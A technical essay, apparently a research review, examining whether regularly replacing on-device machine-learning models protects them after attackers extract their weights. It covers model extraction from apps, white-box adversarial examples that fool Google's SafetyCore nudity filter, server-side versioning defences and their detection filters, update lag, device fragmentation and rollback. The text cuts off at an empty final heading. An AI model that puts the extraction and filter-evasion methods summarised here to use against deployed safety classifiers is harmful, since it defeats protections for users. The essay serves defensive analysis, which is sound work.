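# Update lag, fragmented device fleets and rollback as limits on rotating on-device models

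## What model rotation is and what it assumes about devices

Model rotation is the regular replacement of a deployed machine-learning model with a new version, so that attacks on the old version stop working. The idea comes from research on models that run on a company's own servers. It is also appealing for models inside phones, browsers and cameras, because anyone who owns such a device can try to extract the model and study it for as long as they like. But rotation only works on a device if the old version stops running, which server operators rarely have to think about.

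### Models on the user's device

A trained model consists of a large set of numbers, its weights, and a description of the calculations that use them. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed until the vendor ships a new version. In a cloud service, a phone sends a photograph to the vendor's server and receives an answer. With an on-device model, the vendor ships the weights to the user, and the phone does the calculation. According to *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for such systems on phones, vendors choose this because private data stays on the phone, answers come faster, and the feature works without a network. The drawback is that every user receives a copy of the model. A vendor's fleet is all the devices in use that run some version of its model.

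Extraction means copying the weights out of a device or an app. Some vendors leave the model as an ordinary file. Others encrypt it, but the phone still has to decrypt the weights to use them, and a person with full control of the phone can often capture them at that moment. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of attacks and defences, describes one study that obtained 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps, and another whose automated tool could reuse the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 popular apps. However, Huang and colleagues point out that custom encryption and unusual file formats can make it hard to recover a complete, working model.

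Having a model's weights makes it much easier to create inputs that fool it. During training, software calculates how to change each weight to reduce the model's error. An attacker with the finished weights can adapt this calculation to find how to change each pixel of an image to increase the error. The altered image can look unchanged to a person and still receive the wrong label. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example, and the method a white-box attack, because the attacker can see inside the model. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers, or works from a similar model. In one experiment that Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite, on models from real Android apps, white-box attacks succeeded 89% of the time and ordinary black-box attacks 10%.

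An adversarial example that an attacker builds against one model may also fool another. This is called transfer, and what rotation can achieve depends largely on how much of it occurs between successive versions of a model.

### The SafetyCore study

Android System SafetyCore is a service Google introduced in November 2024. According to Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, it is available for Android 9 and later, and it classifies content only on the device and only when an app requests it. Google says its Messages app uses the service to detect and blur images that may contain nudity, and to warn users who are about to receive, send or forward one. The case for keeping this model on the phone is strong, since the alternative is to send private photographs to a server for inspection. In September 2026, Android Authority reported that Google was working to bring the warnings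 to Android's Photo Picker, the system window through which other apps obtain a user's pictures.

Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, copied the image detector from a Pixel 6 phone and used the copy to build white-box attacks. The attacks could make the detector classify a harmless picture as explicit or an explicit one as harmless. The researchers showed the false alarm in Google Messages, where three slightly altered harmless pictures arrived blurred. For ethical reasons, they chose not to illustrate an explicit picture passing as harmless. They give no success rate over a large set of images, so the study shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

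They write that all Android devices share the same detector, so an attack that works on one phone threatens the others, and that adversarial examples may not transfer to new versions of the model. Their experiment covered one phone and one version of the service, and they tested neither claim. If both claims hold, a vendor has a reason to replace the model often, because an attack that threatens every phone might fail against the next version.

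Copying a model does not give an attacker control over what a victim's phone examines. Huang and colleagues regard this as a serious practical obstacle, because users normally decide what their phones photograph or process. To mislead an app that examines skin lesions, for example, an attacker would have to alter the picture the patient takes. The obstacle is much smaller in a messaging app, where the sender supplies the picture, and it disappears when the user wants to get past the filter.

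### What defences exist

Published defences for on-device models mostly aim to prevent theft. Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched Scopus for peer-reviewed work from January 2019 to December 2025, found 260 distinct publications, and kept 61 after screening, of which 17 describe attacks and 44 describe defences. About two thirds of the defence papers aim to protect the model as intellectual property, although only 4 of the attack papers concern intellectual property. Adversarial attacks are the largest group of attack papers, with 6 of the 17, but the review found no defence paper that targets them.

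The imbalance is real but less absolute than the count of zero suggests, because the review sorts each paper by its main technical contribution. The review's text describes one defence, FakeNN, as protecting against both theft and adversarial attacks, but its table lists only theft. A defence that prevents extraction also makes white-box attacks harder, however it is classified. The sorting rule works in the other direction too, since the review classifies as intellectual property a paper that first reconstructs a model and then attacks it.

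Neither survey lists replacing the model as a class of defence. Huang and colleagues distinguish obfuscation (disguising the model's structure), authorisation (tying its use to permitted apps or users), execution inside a trusted execution environment (a part of the processor isolated from the ordinary operating system), and watermarking, which helps an owner prove that a copy is stolen. The first three try to keep the attacker from getting or using the weights, whereas rotation assumes the attacker already has them.

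### Rotation on a server

*Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for a model's owner to recover after an intruder steals the model from a server. Training a replacement on new data may be impossible because the data can take too long to collect. The paper cites a set of about 10,000 skin images that took 20 years to assemble. Its system, Neo, instead produces many versions of a model from the same training data. When one version leaks, the owner replaces it with another and adds a filter to detect attacks built on the leaked one.

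Neo makes the versions differ by mixing a different set of unrelated images into each one's training data. In the simplest example, a model that sorts pictures of ten kinds of object also learns to put pictures of stop signs into one of its existing categories. The versions perform the original task about equally well, each losing less than one percentage point of accuracy, but the boundaries between their categories lie in slightly different places.

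That shift alone gives little protection. Across the tests, attacks succeeded on average 97.2% of the time against the leaked version and still 86.6% of the time against its successor when the filter was off. The filter does most of the work. It exploits the fact that an attacker tunes an input very closely to the leaked model, so that the leaked model is more certain of the wrong answer than the new one is. For an input *x*, the filter takes the label that the new version gives, measures how badly each model fits that label (its loss), and calculates

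Δ(*x*) is the largest value, over all leaked versions, of the new version's loss on *x* minus the leaked version's loss on *x*.

Δ is close to zero for ordinary inputs, because the two losses are nearly equal, and large for attacks that transfer. The filter flags an input when Δ exceeds a threshold, which the owner sets using known harmless inputs and an acceptable false alarm rate. With a 5% false alarm rate and one leaked version, the filter caught at least 99.3% of the attacks.

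An intruder may, however, return to steal more versions and combine them to build inputs that fit none of them too closely. Shan and colleagues therefore measure success by the number of recoverable breaches, meaning those after which the owner can still deploy a version on which no more than 20% of attacks succeed. Neo averaged between 7.1 and 10.9, depending on the task and the attack method, which they summarise as 7 to 10. When no false alarms were allowed, the number fell as low as about 4 against the most effective attack method. Attacks they designed to evade the filter reduced the number of recoverable breaches by up to 1.7.

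The filter has to run every leaked version alongside the current one. After seven breaches, the time to classify one small image on a desktop graphics processor rose from 5 to 35 milliseconds. On a phone, the same design would use more storage and battery with every rotation, and anyone who extracted the new version would also get all the old ones.

Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, tried to make the versions differ more from one another, so that less depends on the filter. Neo picks its unrelated training images at random, whereas Ding and colleagues train 50 candidate versions and choose as the next one the candidate that best resists attacks built on all its predecessors. In a sequence of eight versions, an attack built on any single version succeeded against another on average 19% of the time for everyday objects, 13% for skin cancer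 and 2% for faces. But attacks built on all seven earlier versions together succeeded against the eighth version of the object classifier 75.2% of the time, and 22.5% with Neo's filter added.

Related work changes the model without waiting for a leak. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) addresses the problem that an attack that has worked once on a fixed model keeps working. Its system answers each query from a pool of models and, after a set number of queries, replaces the pool with a new one prepared in advance.

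All three designs assume that one operator controls every running copy. Neo's operator hosts the model on a server, can take the leaked version out of service there, and moves the training data to an offline machine. Ding and colleagues recommend training replacements ahead of time so they can be swapped in at once, because leaving a breached model active is "clearly undesirable". Morphence requires someone to see and count every query, but an on-device model answers queries that never reach the vendor.

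Neo and its successor start a rotation only after a sign of a break-in, such as a warning from an intrusion-detection system. Someone who copies a model from their own phone may not trigger any alarm at the vendor. A vendor of on-device models would therefore have to assume that each version leaks on the day it ships, and rotate on a fixed schedule.

### The argument in five premises

For rotation to protect a fleet of devices, all of the following have to be true:

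1. An attack fits the version on which the attacker built it.
2. It works less well on the successor.
3. The successor arrives before the attacker has redone the work.
4. The old version stops running everywhere.
5. Nobody can bring the old version back.

There is good experimental evidence that an attack closely fits the model version it was built on, since Neo's filter could not work otherwise. The fit loosens as the attacker collects more versions. When the attacker had seven leaked versions of the object classifier, the share of attacks the filter caught fell to 81%. Attackers can also collect versions more easily from devices than from servers, because the vendor delivers each version to the attacker's own phone.

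Whether an attack works less well on the successor depends on how the vendor makes that model. Ding and colleagues found that retraining on the same data, with a different random starting point or a different order of examples, produces models vulnerable to much the same attacks. A vendor who ships a routine update every month may therefore gain little protection from rotation. Attacks transfer less between versions designed to differ, at an average of 2 to 19%.

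Staying ahead of the attacker is probably the hardest of the three to achieve on devices. In the server studies, the attacker cannot see inside the new version until the next break-in. A phone owner has the new version as soon as the update arrives and, with the tools from the previous attack, may not need long to see inside it. Neither the three server-side papers nor the SafetyCore study measures how long this takes.

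Even if every successor defeats every old attack and vendors always ship in time, the attacker still has the old weights and every input built on them. Those inputs still work on any device that runs the old version.

Retiring a model on a server is close to automatic. The operator stops the old model, and every later query goes to the new one, regardless of the user or device. The operator can overlook a machine or restore an outdated backup by mistake, but can find and correct the error without the users' help. Outsiders cannot bring the old version back unless they break in again and take control of the service.

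After a vendor releases a new on-device model, the old one stays in use on each phone until that phone obtains the new model through an app store, a system update or a background download, and switches to it. Some phones do this late, and others may lack the hardware or vendor support to do it at all. SafetyCore alone is meant for every Android release since 2018, on phones from many manufacturers. A phone that has switched might also accept the old model again, because that model still carries the vendor's genuine signature. Rollback attacks exploit this. None of the server-side designs had to account for how many devices keep running an old model, for how long, or whether the others can be moved back to it.

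## Update lag: where a new model stalls and for how long

A phone may still run last month's model because it is waiting for its manufacturer, a Wi-Fi connection or its owner, or because no new model is coming. The wait depends largely on how the model reaches the device. A browser can fetch a new model by itself, whereas a model built into a phone's operating system may need the manufacturer, a mobile carrier and the owner to act in turn.

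### The parts of the delay

Update lag, the time between the release of a new version and its use on a given device, has five parts:

update lag = release delay + rollout delay + download delay + installation delay + loading delay

Release delay is the time until someone offers the new version to that kind of device. It is close to zero if the model's developer also controls delivery, but can last months if a phone manufacturer first has to build the model into its own edition of Android.

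Rollout delay arises because vendors often use staged rollouts, offering an update to a small share of devices, watching for crashes, and then increasing the share. This limits the damage from a faulty model, but someone with a phone in the first group can begin to study the new version while most of the fleet still runs the old one.

To download the model, the device needs enough free storage and a network connection, which sometimes must be Wi-Fi. Installation may then require a restart or the owner's approval. Even then, a program that has already loaded the old weights into memory keeps using them until it reloads the file or restarts. On Android, this can happen even when an updater has replaced the file with a new one of the same name, because a program that has the old file open can still read its contents.

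A device's total delay is the sum of its five delays, but the median total across a fleet is not the sum of the five medians, because a phone that is slow at one step may be quick at another.

A device with an old model may be late, offline or never going to update. A late device will update once some condition changes, such as when it joins a Wi-Fi network. An offline device cannot check for a new version, but its old model keeps working. How much this matters depends on where the model's inputs come from. A phone with no connection cannot receive an altered picture by message, but a disconnected camera still films whatever passes in front of it. Other devices will never update because their hardware cannot run the new model, the manufacturer has ended support, or the owner has turned updates off.

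These differences make lag hard to measure. A survey on a single day cannot distinguish devices that are late from those that will never update, and it may miss offline devices. A study that follows devices over time can calculate a delay only for those that eventually update, so devices that never update do not lengthen the median delay.

### Models that arrive with an app

The simplest way to deliver a model is to put it inside the app's installation package. To change the model, the developer publishes a new version of the app, and the user or the store's automatic updater installs it. Anything that blocks app updates, such as full storage on the phone or a developer who has abandoned the app, therefore blocks model updates too. Installing the new package replaces the old one and its model, but not any copy of the model that the app had saved in its own storage.

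In 2021, apps on Google Play that used machine learning usually shipped their models inside the app itself. Almeida, Laskaridis and colleagues examined 16,653 of the store's most popular free apps in *Smart at what cost?* (2021) and extracted models from 342 of them. They found none in the companion files that Google Play offered with the apps. Their tool could not follow downloads from other servers, but only 377 of the apps contained machine-learning software, so at most 35 could have relied entirely on models that were encrypted, disguised or downloaded later.

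Google Play has since introduced a separate container for models, the AI pack. According to Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)*, a developer uploads AI packs along with the app and chooses how Play delivers them. Play delivers an install-time pack with the app, downloads a fast-follow pack in the background after installation, and downloads an on-demand pack when the app requests it.

Play updates AI packs together with the app binary, so the separate container does not give the model its own update schedule. To replace a model, the developer has to publish a new app release, even if nothing else has changed. Developers can stage the rollout through Play, which adds further delay. Users do not have to download the model again if a release leaves it unchanged.

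Large fast-follow and on-demand packs can stall on the phone. Without Wi-Fi, a download over 200 MB does not start until the user agrees to use mobile data in a dialog that the app has to open. If the app does not open it, the download waits for Wi-Fi. A large download that loses Wi-Fi partway through also waits for consent or Wi-Fi. Someone who installed the app from outside the store may also have to accept a dialog that makes Play update the app, after which the app must request its packs again.

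The 200 MB rule hardly affects the small models that earlier studies describe. *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications* (Li, Dang et al., 2022) reports a median size of about 27 MB for whole apps with an on-device neural network. Generative models are much larger. Google limits each AI pack to 1.5 GB after compression and the whole app to 4 GB. A developer's blog post, *Delivering Large LLMs via Google Play AI Pack* (May 2026), reports that Play rejected packs containing two of Google's Gemma 4 models (2.4 and 3.4 GB) for exceeding these limits. Developers have to split such a model across several packs or deliver it another way.

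An install-time pack is part of the installed app, so a new release replaces it. The other two kinds of pack are kept in the app's internal storage, and a developer can call a function to schedule their removal.

Some developers avoid the store's schedule by making the app download its model from their own server. *Android On-device AI Model Delivery and Version Management* describes one such system, in which the app periodically checks the server for which version to use. The updater writes new data to a temporary file and renames the file only when it is complete, so an interruption cannot leave half a model in place.

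With this method, the developer has to build and maintain the updater, but neither the store nor the user has to approve each new model. An app that checks for updates only while it is running may keep an old model for months if the user seldom opens it. In the system described in the blog post, the app returns to the previous usable version after several crashes in a row, and the server can also order it to uninstall the current one. Rollback works without a new download only if the old file stays on the phone.

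### Models that Google delivers directly

On recent Android phones, apps can share a single model through AICore, a system service that runs Gemini Nano, Google's small generative model. According to Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation, AICore distributes and updates the model, so app developers do not have to. AICore has no direct internet access and obtains models through a separate open-source app, Private Compute Services.

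Apps reach Gemini Nano through ML Kit, Google's toolkit for developers. InfoQ (2025) reported that ML Kit downloads the model automatically if the phone needs it, and that developers can start the download in advance. This helps a phone that has no model yet, but Google decides when to replace that model with a later one.

Google's *About Android AICore* explains that AICore may keep the old model alongside the new one for up to three days, so that the phone can switch back immediately if the new one fails. The phone deletes the extra copy when the system confirms that the update is stable. Scam detection is one of the features that use the shared model, according to 9to5Google's *Google explains why Android AICore occasionally takes up more storage* (2026), so some attackers have a reason to want the older version.

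Users can undo AICore updates too. According to Google's *AICore Developer Preview program*, they leave the test programme for unfinished models by removing the AICore updates and reinstalling the production version. The phone then has to download its models again before the features work.

Chrome manages its own copy of Gemini Nano. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome checks for a new version when it starts, downloads it in the background, and switches to it without a restart. Every new request then goes to the new model, with almost no loading delay. But a user who leaves the browser open for weeks may delay the check for just as long.

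Each update is a full download, because the weights can differ greatly between versions and calculating the differences for such large files can be slow. The same problem affects rotation on any channel, since versions that a vendor designs to differ from one another leave little for a partial update to reuse. Chrome also uses LoRA weights, small additions that adapt the model to a particular task, and checks for new ones every day. Each rotation of the base model requires new LoRA weights as well.

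Android Authority reported that a computer needs about 20 GB of free space to download Chrome's roughly 4 GB model. Google waives the initial space check when a model is already installed, so a shortage of space is more likely to block a first download than a replacement. Chrome deletes the model if free space falls below a certain threshold, if an employer's policy disables the feature, or if the user has gone 30 days without meeting other conditions, which may include using the feature.

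Chrome does not fetch a deleted model again until a website or other application requests it. This is a relatively safe way for an update to fail, because the computer ends up with no model instead of an old one. The user may lose some protection, though, because the model also powers scam detection, according to a Google spokesperson quoted in Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*.

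### Models inside operating systems and cameras

A model inside an operating-system image changes only when the image does. On Android, Google publishes its changes, chip makers supply theirs where needed, and phone manufacturers combine and test them (Jones, Yen and colleagues, *Deploying Android Security Updates*, 2020). Carriers usually approve the result before it reaches users. A successful installation replaces the old system files, including any model among them.

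The chain is slow partly because phones vary so much. In *50 Shades of Support*, Acar, Tuncay and colleagues (2024) estimate that Samsung has to prepare about 20,000 variations of each security update to cover every combination of phone model, country and carrier. A vendor whose on-device model is part of the system image has to wait for this work, even if the new model would run unchanged on every phone.

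Apple, which makes both the phones and the operating system, delivers its models by three routes, according to *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026). Some models are part of the signed system and change only with an operating-system update. Apple can deliver others separately from the system image, through a mechanism for testing variants. The device downloads others on demand and stores them outside the system volume. A system update replaces the built-in models but need not remove files stored elsewhere.

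One feature can depend on more than one update route. On an iOS 26.1 test device, Agyemang and colleagues could not at first load the Brazilian Portuguese model that sorts text messages, because a language file it needs had not arrived. The model worked in a later session, after the file had downloaded. A vendor that tracks only operating-system versions would miss such delays.

Cameras and other embedded devices often store their models in firmware, the manufacturer's built-in software. The manufacturer has to prepare new firmware for each product, and the owner or an installer may have to apply it. Some cameras are on closed networks, so they cannot contact the manufacturer. Only some products keep the old firmware in a backup area.

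### How often vendors change their models

A fast channel helps only if vendors use it, and most of the apps that Li and colleagues studied showed no change of model. The researchers took apps from AndroZoo, a large archive of Android apps, extracted the models from the current and earlier versions of each app, and compared the files' hashes (short codes that change if a file changes). Of 23,466 AI apps, 4,818 had received an update, and 2,225 of those (46%) had changed a model, which is only 9.5% of all the AI apps.

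These figures show whether a model ever changed, not how often. They may be too low, because the archive may lack some versions of an app and the method misses models that an app downloads later. They may also overstate changes that matter for security, since a hash changes even if a developer only converts the model to another file format. No newer count of this kind and size appears to exist.

Almeida and colleagues found 821 models in popular apps in February 2020 and 1,666 in April 2021, but this growth doesn't show that developers replaced older models. Only 318 of the later models were unique, because many developers had used the same ready-made ones. No single vendor can rotate a model that many unrelated apps contain, because each developer has to publish an update. An attacker needs only one copy to study the model used in all of those apps.

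A developer can change a model built into an app only by updating the app. In data from 2012, *A Longitudinal Study of Google Play* (2018) found that the most popular apps received updates every 20 to 60 days. Half of the less popular apps received at least one update within 100 days. These intervals may be shorter today.

More recent evidence from Apple devices shows that a model can remain unchanged across several major iOS versions. Agyemang and colleagues extracted six text-message filter files from an iPhone X running iOS 16.7. Four were byte-for-byte identical to files on their iOS 26.1 test device, although iOS 26 came three major versions later. An attack that depends only on those weights would need no changes to work on the newer version.

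Google describes its Gemini Nano updates for Chrome as regular but gives no interval. The evidence therefore does not show that vendors commonly replace models as often as rotation would require. Developers of the apps with no observed change may have had no reason to update a working model, so the lack of change does not show how quickly they could replace one after an attack.

### How long devices take to update

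Most measurements of update lag concern apps or operating systems, not models. A 2012 study of app stores found that almost half of users would still have a vulnerable version of an app seven days after the developer published a fix. Automatic updates are now routine, so this figure is of limited use as an estimate for current phones.

Jones and colleagues measured delays in the delivery of Android updates from Google to users. They compared Google's monthly security bulletins with 1,953 update announcements from the four largest US carriers between August 2015 and December 2019, covering 274 device models from 25 manufacturers. Manufacturers and carriers took a median of 24 days to release an update.

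To find out when phones installed the updates, the researchers used 152 million requests to a US social network in 2019, linked to 9.1 million user identifiers. Each request included text identifying the phone's software. After a carrier announced an update, a median of 11 more days passed before it appeared in these data. The two medians add up to 35 days, which is only a rough estimate of the total delay.

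The 11-day figure probably overstates how long users waited to install the update. People logged in to the social network every 6.12 days on average, so a phone might have updated several days before its next login. Carriers also release updates in batches, so the rollout caused some of the delay. The figure doesn't separate the time before each phone was offered the update, the time spent downloading it, and the time its owner took to install it.

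Project Treble, a change to Android's design, separates Google's part of the system from the manufacturer's so that updates require less work. Jones and colleagues found that security updates became available for Treble phones seven days sooner on average, but still took 19 days.

Acar and colleagues studied a longer period and more of each phone's life, collecting 366,592 official update records from 2014 to 2023 for 599 devices from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google. They measured the time between Google publishing a set of security fixes and the manufacturer releasing software that contained them. They did not measure when users installed the software, so their figures cover only the first part of update lag.

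Samsung supplied about 97% of the records. It promises some phones monthly updates and others quarterly or biannual ones, and moves many phones to a slower schedule as they age. The average release delay was 25 days for phones with monthly support, 42 with quarterly, and 62 with biannual. For some models Samsung still supported, it reached 300 days.

The median time between updates was 30 days with monthly support, 53 days with quarterly support and 91 days with biannual support. If a vendor put a new model in the operating system every month, a phone with a 91-day interval could receive only about one version in three, however fast it downloaded each update.

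Delays also differed by country. Samsung phones with monthly support received 37.5 to 39 updates in the five best-served countries, with delays of 18 to 21 days. In the five worst-served countries, all in Latin America and the Caribbean, they received 15 to 17 updates, with delays of around 50 days. Support lasted almost equally long in both groups, about three years. An average for the whole fleet would not show these differences between countries.

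Even phones on the monthly list may not get updates. When Acar and colleagues examined Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold3 5G, most variants were receiving updates, but four US variants had received none for almost ten months. Average release delay does not capture such cases well because it excludes updates that the manufacturer never releases.

Other manufacturers had shorter release delays, averaging 32 days for Xiaomi and 35 for Oppo, although both supported their phones for less time than Samsung. Google delivered every monthly update to its Pixel phones without added delay, which a company can achieve when it controls both the operating system and a small range of phones.

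A larger study with newer data, *Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates* (Deng, Acar and colleagues, 2026), covers 567,000 update records for 904 devices from six manufacturers, across 98 countries and the years 2014 to 2024. The researchers again found notable differences in release timing between manufacturers, device types and regions. The two research teams overlap, so this study is more an extension of the earlier work than an independent check, but it makes it less likely that the differences were peculiar to the original four manufacturers.

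The situation is better for phones that companies manage. Apurva Kumar and Michael Peck of Microsoft (2024) examined Android devices enrolled in Intune, Microsoft's system for managing work devices, during one week in January 2024. They looked at the 100 most common device models, which made up 44% of the certified Android devices in the system. Security fixes no more than one month old were available for 61 of these models, and fixes no more than three months old were available for 81.

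Devices did not always install available updates. For 32 of the 100 models, the median device was at least two months behind the newest fixes seen on that model, and for six models the gap was at least ten months. At least three of those six were commercial devices, not consumer phones. The researchers suggest that businesses were controlling updates carefully because they depended on the devices, but poor internet connections or delays by carriers could also explain the gap.

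Rugged devices for demanding workplaces varied much more than ordinary work phones in both the availability and installation of updates. Of the devices measured, they are the closest to industrial cameras. An organisation may prefer an old system that works to an update that could interrupt production. It might treat a new model the same way, particularly if the model could change what the camera detects.

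Kumar and Peck also found that iPhones and iPads adopted new versions faster than Android devices overall. The gap was much smaller for Android models that Google recommends for office workers. These findings don't describe phones in general, because an employer can require updates and block devices that fall behind.

### What patch lag can say about model lag

Operating-system patch lag is only a proxy for model update lag. It includes delays that some models avoid and omits delays that affect only models. Whether it is likely to overestimate or underestimate a model's lag depends on the channel that delivers the model.

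| Channel | Android patch lag is probably | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Model inside an app | Too long | App stores bypass manufacturers and carriers, but abandoned apps may never update |
| AI pack | Too long for small models | Large packs may also wait for Wi-Fi or consent |
| Download at run time | Too long for apps in regular use | Apps that users rarely open may take longer |
| AICore | Too long on supported phones | Google manages the model separately from the system image |
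| Android system image | About right or too short | The model follows the same route, but not every update contains a new one |
| Chrome component | Too long | Chrome downloads and loads the model itself, though it must start first |
| Apple's built-in models | Too long | Apple controls the whole chain and users adopt new versions faster |
| Camera firmware | Too short | Owners may update by hand, or keep the camera offline |

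These entries are judgements based on how each channel works, not measurements. Related evidence supports the entries that bypass the system image. Google already updates some Android components through Google Play without the manufacturer's help, and Acar and colleagues counted 25 of them. Microsoft points out that these components can be current on a phone with an old security patch level. A phone can therefore look months out of date in a patch study and still have a recent model.

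A vendor that relied on patch levels could just as easily make the opposite error, counting a phone as protected because it has the latest security fixes when its model is old. The vendor may not have replaced the model, as with Apple's four identical files, or a large download may be waiting for Wi-Fi.

There appears to be no published measurement of how quickly a new model version spreads through a fleet on any of these channels. On Android, Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* describes a function, getBaseModelName(), that returns the version of Gemini Nano on the phone. The developer of a popular app could record this over time to see how fast each version replaced the last. Chrome gives websites no equivalent function, although a user can look up the version by hand. Even the Android data would be ambiguous, because a phone with an older version may not have updated yet, or may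 already have the newest version it can run.

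## Fragmentation: devices that cannot take the new model

A fleet is fragmented when lasting differences in hardware, operating system or support prevent one version of a model from running on every device. Waiting long enough resolves update lag but not fragmentation. After a release, the share of devices with the old model falls for a while and then levels off above zero. After that, it shrinks only as people replace their phones, unless the vendor makes another model that the remaining phones can run.

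It can be hard to tell at the time whether a phone is late to get a new model or cannot take it. In May 2026, 9to5Google reported that Google's Pixel 9 phones and Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold7 both had the second generation of Gemini Nano, which was too old for Gemini Intelligence, Google's newest set of AI features. Android Authority's *Gemini Intelligence exposes the problem with Google’s 7-year Pixel promise* criticised Google for leaving out a phone it had promised to update for seven years. By November, Google listed the Pixel 9 under the third generation, while the Fold7 was still under the second.

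### Four causes

An old operating system is the most familiar reason a device cannot take a new model. Developers choose the oldest Android version that each app release supports. If they raise that minimum, phones running older versions stop receiving new releases and keep the last compatible one, along with its model.

Chips and memory matter more for large models, because a phone has to hold a model's weights in memory while the model runs. Google requires at least 12 GB of memory and an approved chip for Gemini Intelligence. Apple's most capable on-device model also needs 12 GB, which excludes the standard iPhone 17, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Most Powerful On-Device AI Now Requires iPhone 17 Pro* (2026). Owners of excluded phones cannot add memory, so they need a smaller model or a new phone.

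Chips also differ in which software they can run. Some machine-learning programs use Vulkan, a standard interface to the graphics processor. In Google's statistics for November 2025, about 27% of handheld Android devices supported Vulkan 1.3 or later, and 7% did not support Vulkan. A model that needed version 1.3 would not run on the other 73% unless the developer supplied a slower way to run it.

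The manufacturer's support period also limits which phones can take a new model. When support ends, the phone receives no more Android versions, so any model inside the system image stays unchanged. A short support period can exclude a phone from the start. 9to5Google reported in May that phones with Gemini Intelligence had to receive at least five Android upgrades and six years of security updates over their lifetime.

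Finally, some Android devices, including many phones sold in China, lack Google Play services, the background software Google uses to support apps and update its own components. A vendor that delivers models only through Google's channels cannot reach these devices, though it might reach them through a manufacturer's app store or a direct download.

### Android versions in use

Google no longer publishes a regularly updated chart of Android versions, but it occasionally adds figures to Android Studio, its programming tool. *Android 17 is barely making a dent* (Sharma, 2026) reports the October 2026 figures, which *Android 17 běží jen na 1 % mobilů* (Kurfürst, 2026) dates to 19 October. The previous figures, from 1 December 2025, appear in heise online's *New numbers on version distribution*.

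| Android version | December 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | not yet released | 1% |
| 16 | 7.5% | 25.4% |
| 15 | 19.3% | 14.7% |
| 14 | 17.2% | 15.3% |
| 13 | 13.9% | 11.8% |
| 12 | 11.4% | 9.6% |
| 11 | 13.7% | 10.5% |
| 10 or older | 17.0% | 11.7% |

Android 17 had reached only 1% of devices four months after its release, but much of that shortfall is lag, because many phones with Android 16 will receive the update once their manufacturers have prepared it. Android 16 was on 7.5% of devices almost six months after its release and on 25.4% by the following October.

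The older versions are a better guide to fragmentation, since few phones that far behind are likely to receive another major version. In October 2026, 43.6% of devices ran Android 13 or older, and 31.8% ran Android 12 or older, even though Google had ended support for Android 12 in March 2025.

The share with Android 13 or older had been 56.0% in December 2025, so it fell by more than 12 percentage points in under a year. But a newer version of Android had also come out, and the share of devices four or more versions behind the newest rose slightly, from 42.1% in December to 43.6% in October. A vendor that required one of the four newest versions for each new model would have excluded almost the same share of devices both times, because people replaced and updated their phones about as fast as the requirement rose.

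These figures cover devices that contacted the Google Play Store over seven days. They leave out phones that were offline all week and phones without Google Play. The offline phones could not have downloaded a new model that week either, so the figures probably understate the number of phones in use that a new model cannot reach. How the omissions affect the version shares is less clear, because a phone without Google Play may be new and run a recent version of Android.

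The figures also don't describe the users of any particular app. Walker (2026), in *Survey says nearly 3 in 5 readers are already on Android 17*, reported that 58.2% of those who answered an Android Authority reader poll had Android 17. People who read about Android and choose to answer a poll about it are an extreme case, but a banking app and a game could also have quite different users. A vendor can check its own fleet in Google's Play Console, which breaks down an app's installations by Android version, memory and chip.

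### Three generations of Gemini Nano

The generation of Gemini Nano on a device depends on its hardware. Google's November documentation lists the device models on which apps can use Gemini Nano directly: 27 with nano-v2, 39 with nano-v3 and 7 with nano-v4. All three generations are in use at once, so an app has to check which one a device has. The counts include some tablets and laptops, and do not show how many of each device people own.

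A phone's age does not reliably indicate which model generation it has. The Xiaomi 17 Ultra has nano-v2, although it is newer than the Pixel 9, which has nano-v3. Phones in the same product family can also differ: the vivo X200 has nano-v3, but the X200 FE has nano-v2. Samsung's Galaxy S25 supports Google's ready-made features, such as summarisation, but is not on the list of phones that allow direct access to the model, so the documentation does not show which generation it has.

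The newest generation may contain more than one model. 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* describes a smaller version designed for speed and a larger one for more complex tasks. Google planned both for new flagship phones. By August 2026, the only listed phones with Nano 4 were the four Pixel 11 models and three Samsung folding phones. According to Android Authority's *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?* (2026), the newest features depend more on a phone's hardware than on its Android version.

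The Fold7 cannot get nano-v3 for now, but Google could retrain nano-v2 and send the phone new weights under the same name. Google's list identifies only the model generation, so it does not show whether the Fold7's weights have changed.

### One successor for each hardware group

A vendor with such a fleet could design every new model for its weakest phones. The whole fleet could then switch models together, but owners of expensive phones would get a worse model than their hardware can run. The vendor could instead make a separate successor for each hardware group, but that would multiply the work of every rotation.

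That work includes testing as well as training. Google gives each ready-made feature its own LoRA weights and settings on top of Nano. According to InfoQ, both software and people then rate the results. Google offers four such features (image description, summarisation, proofreading and rewriting), so replacing all three generations of Nano could mean adapting and testing up to 12 combinations. Google (2025) says it makes many improvements to keep the features' quality consistent across model versions.

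Versions that resist old attacks would cost even more. At 50 candidates per new version, Ding and colleagues' method would need 150 candidates to cover three hardware groups. That may be affordable for a small classifier but is much less likely to be affordable for a generative model. A successor also costs a vendor roughly as much for a small group of old phones as for a large group of new ones, so the old phones are the least likely to get one.

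If a group of phones gets no successor model, the vendor can leave the old model running or withdraw the feature. If the old model stays, attacks on it keep working for as long as people use those phones. Withdrawing the feature ends attacks on the model, but if it is a safety feature such as a nudity filter, removing it also lets through the content that attackers wanted to get past it.

Another option is to move the feature to a server. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a Google speaker recommended a cloud model for phones that lack Nano. The vendor could rotate that model easily, but users' data would have to leave their phones.

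Google's speech recognition for apps shows why a vendor might keep an old model. In July 2026, Google offered the newer generative model only on Pixel 10 phones, and a traditional model on most devices with Android 12 or later. To retire the traditional model on those other devices, Google would have had to remove speech recognition from them or make another model small enough to replace it.

### Old phones with new models

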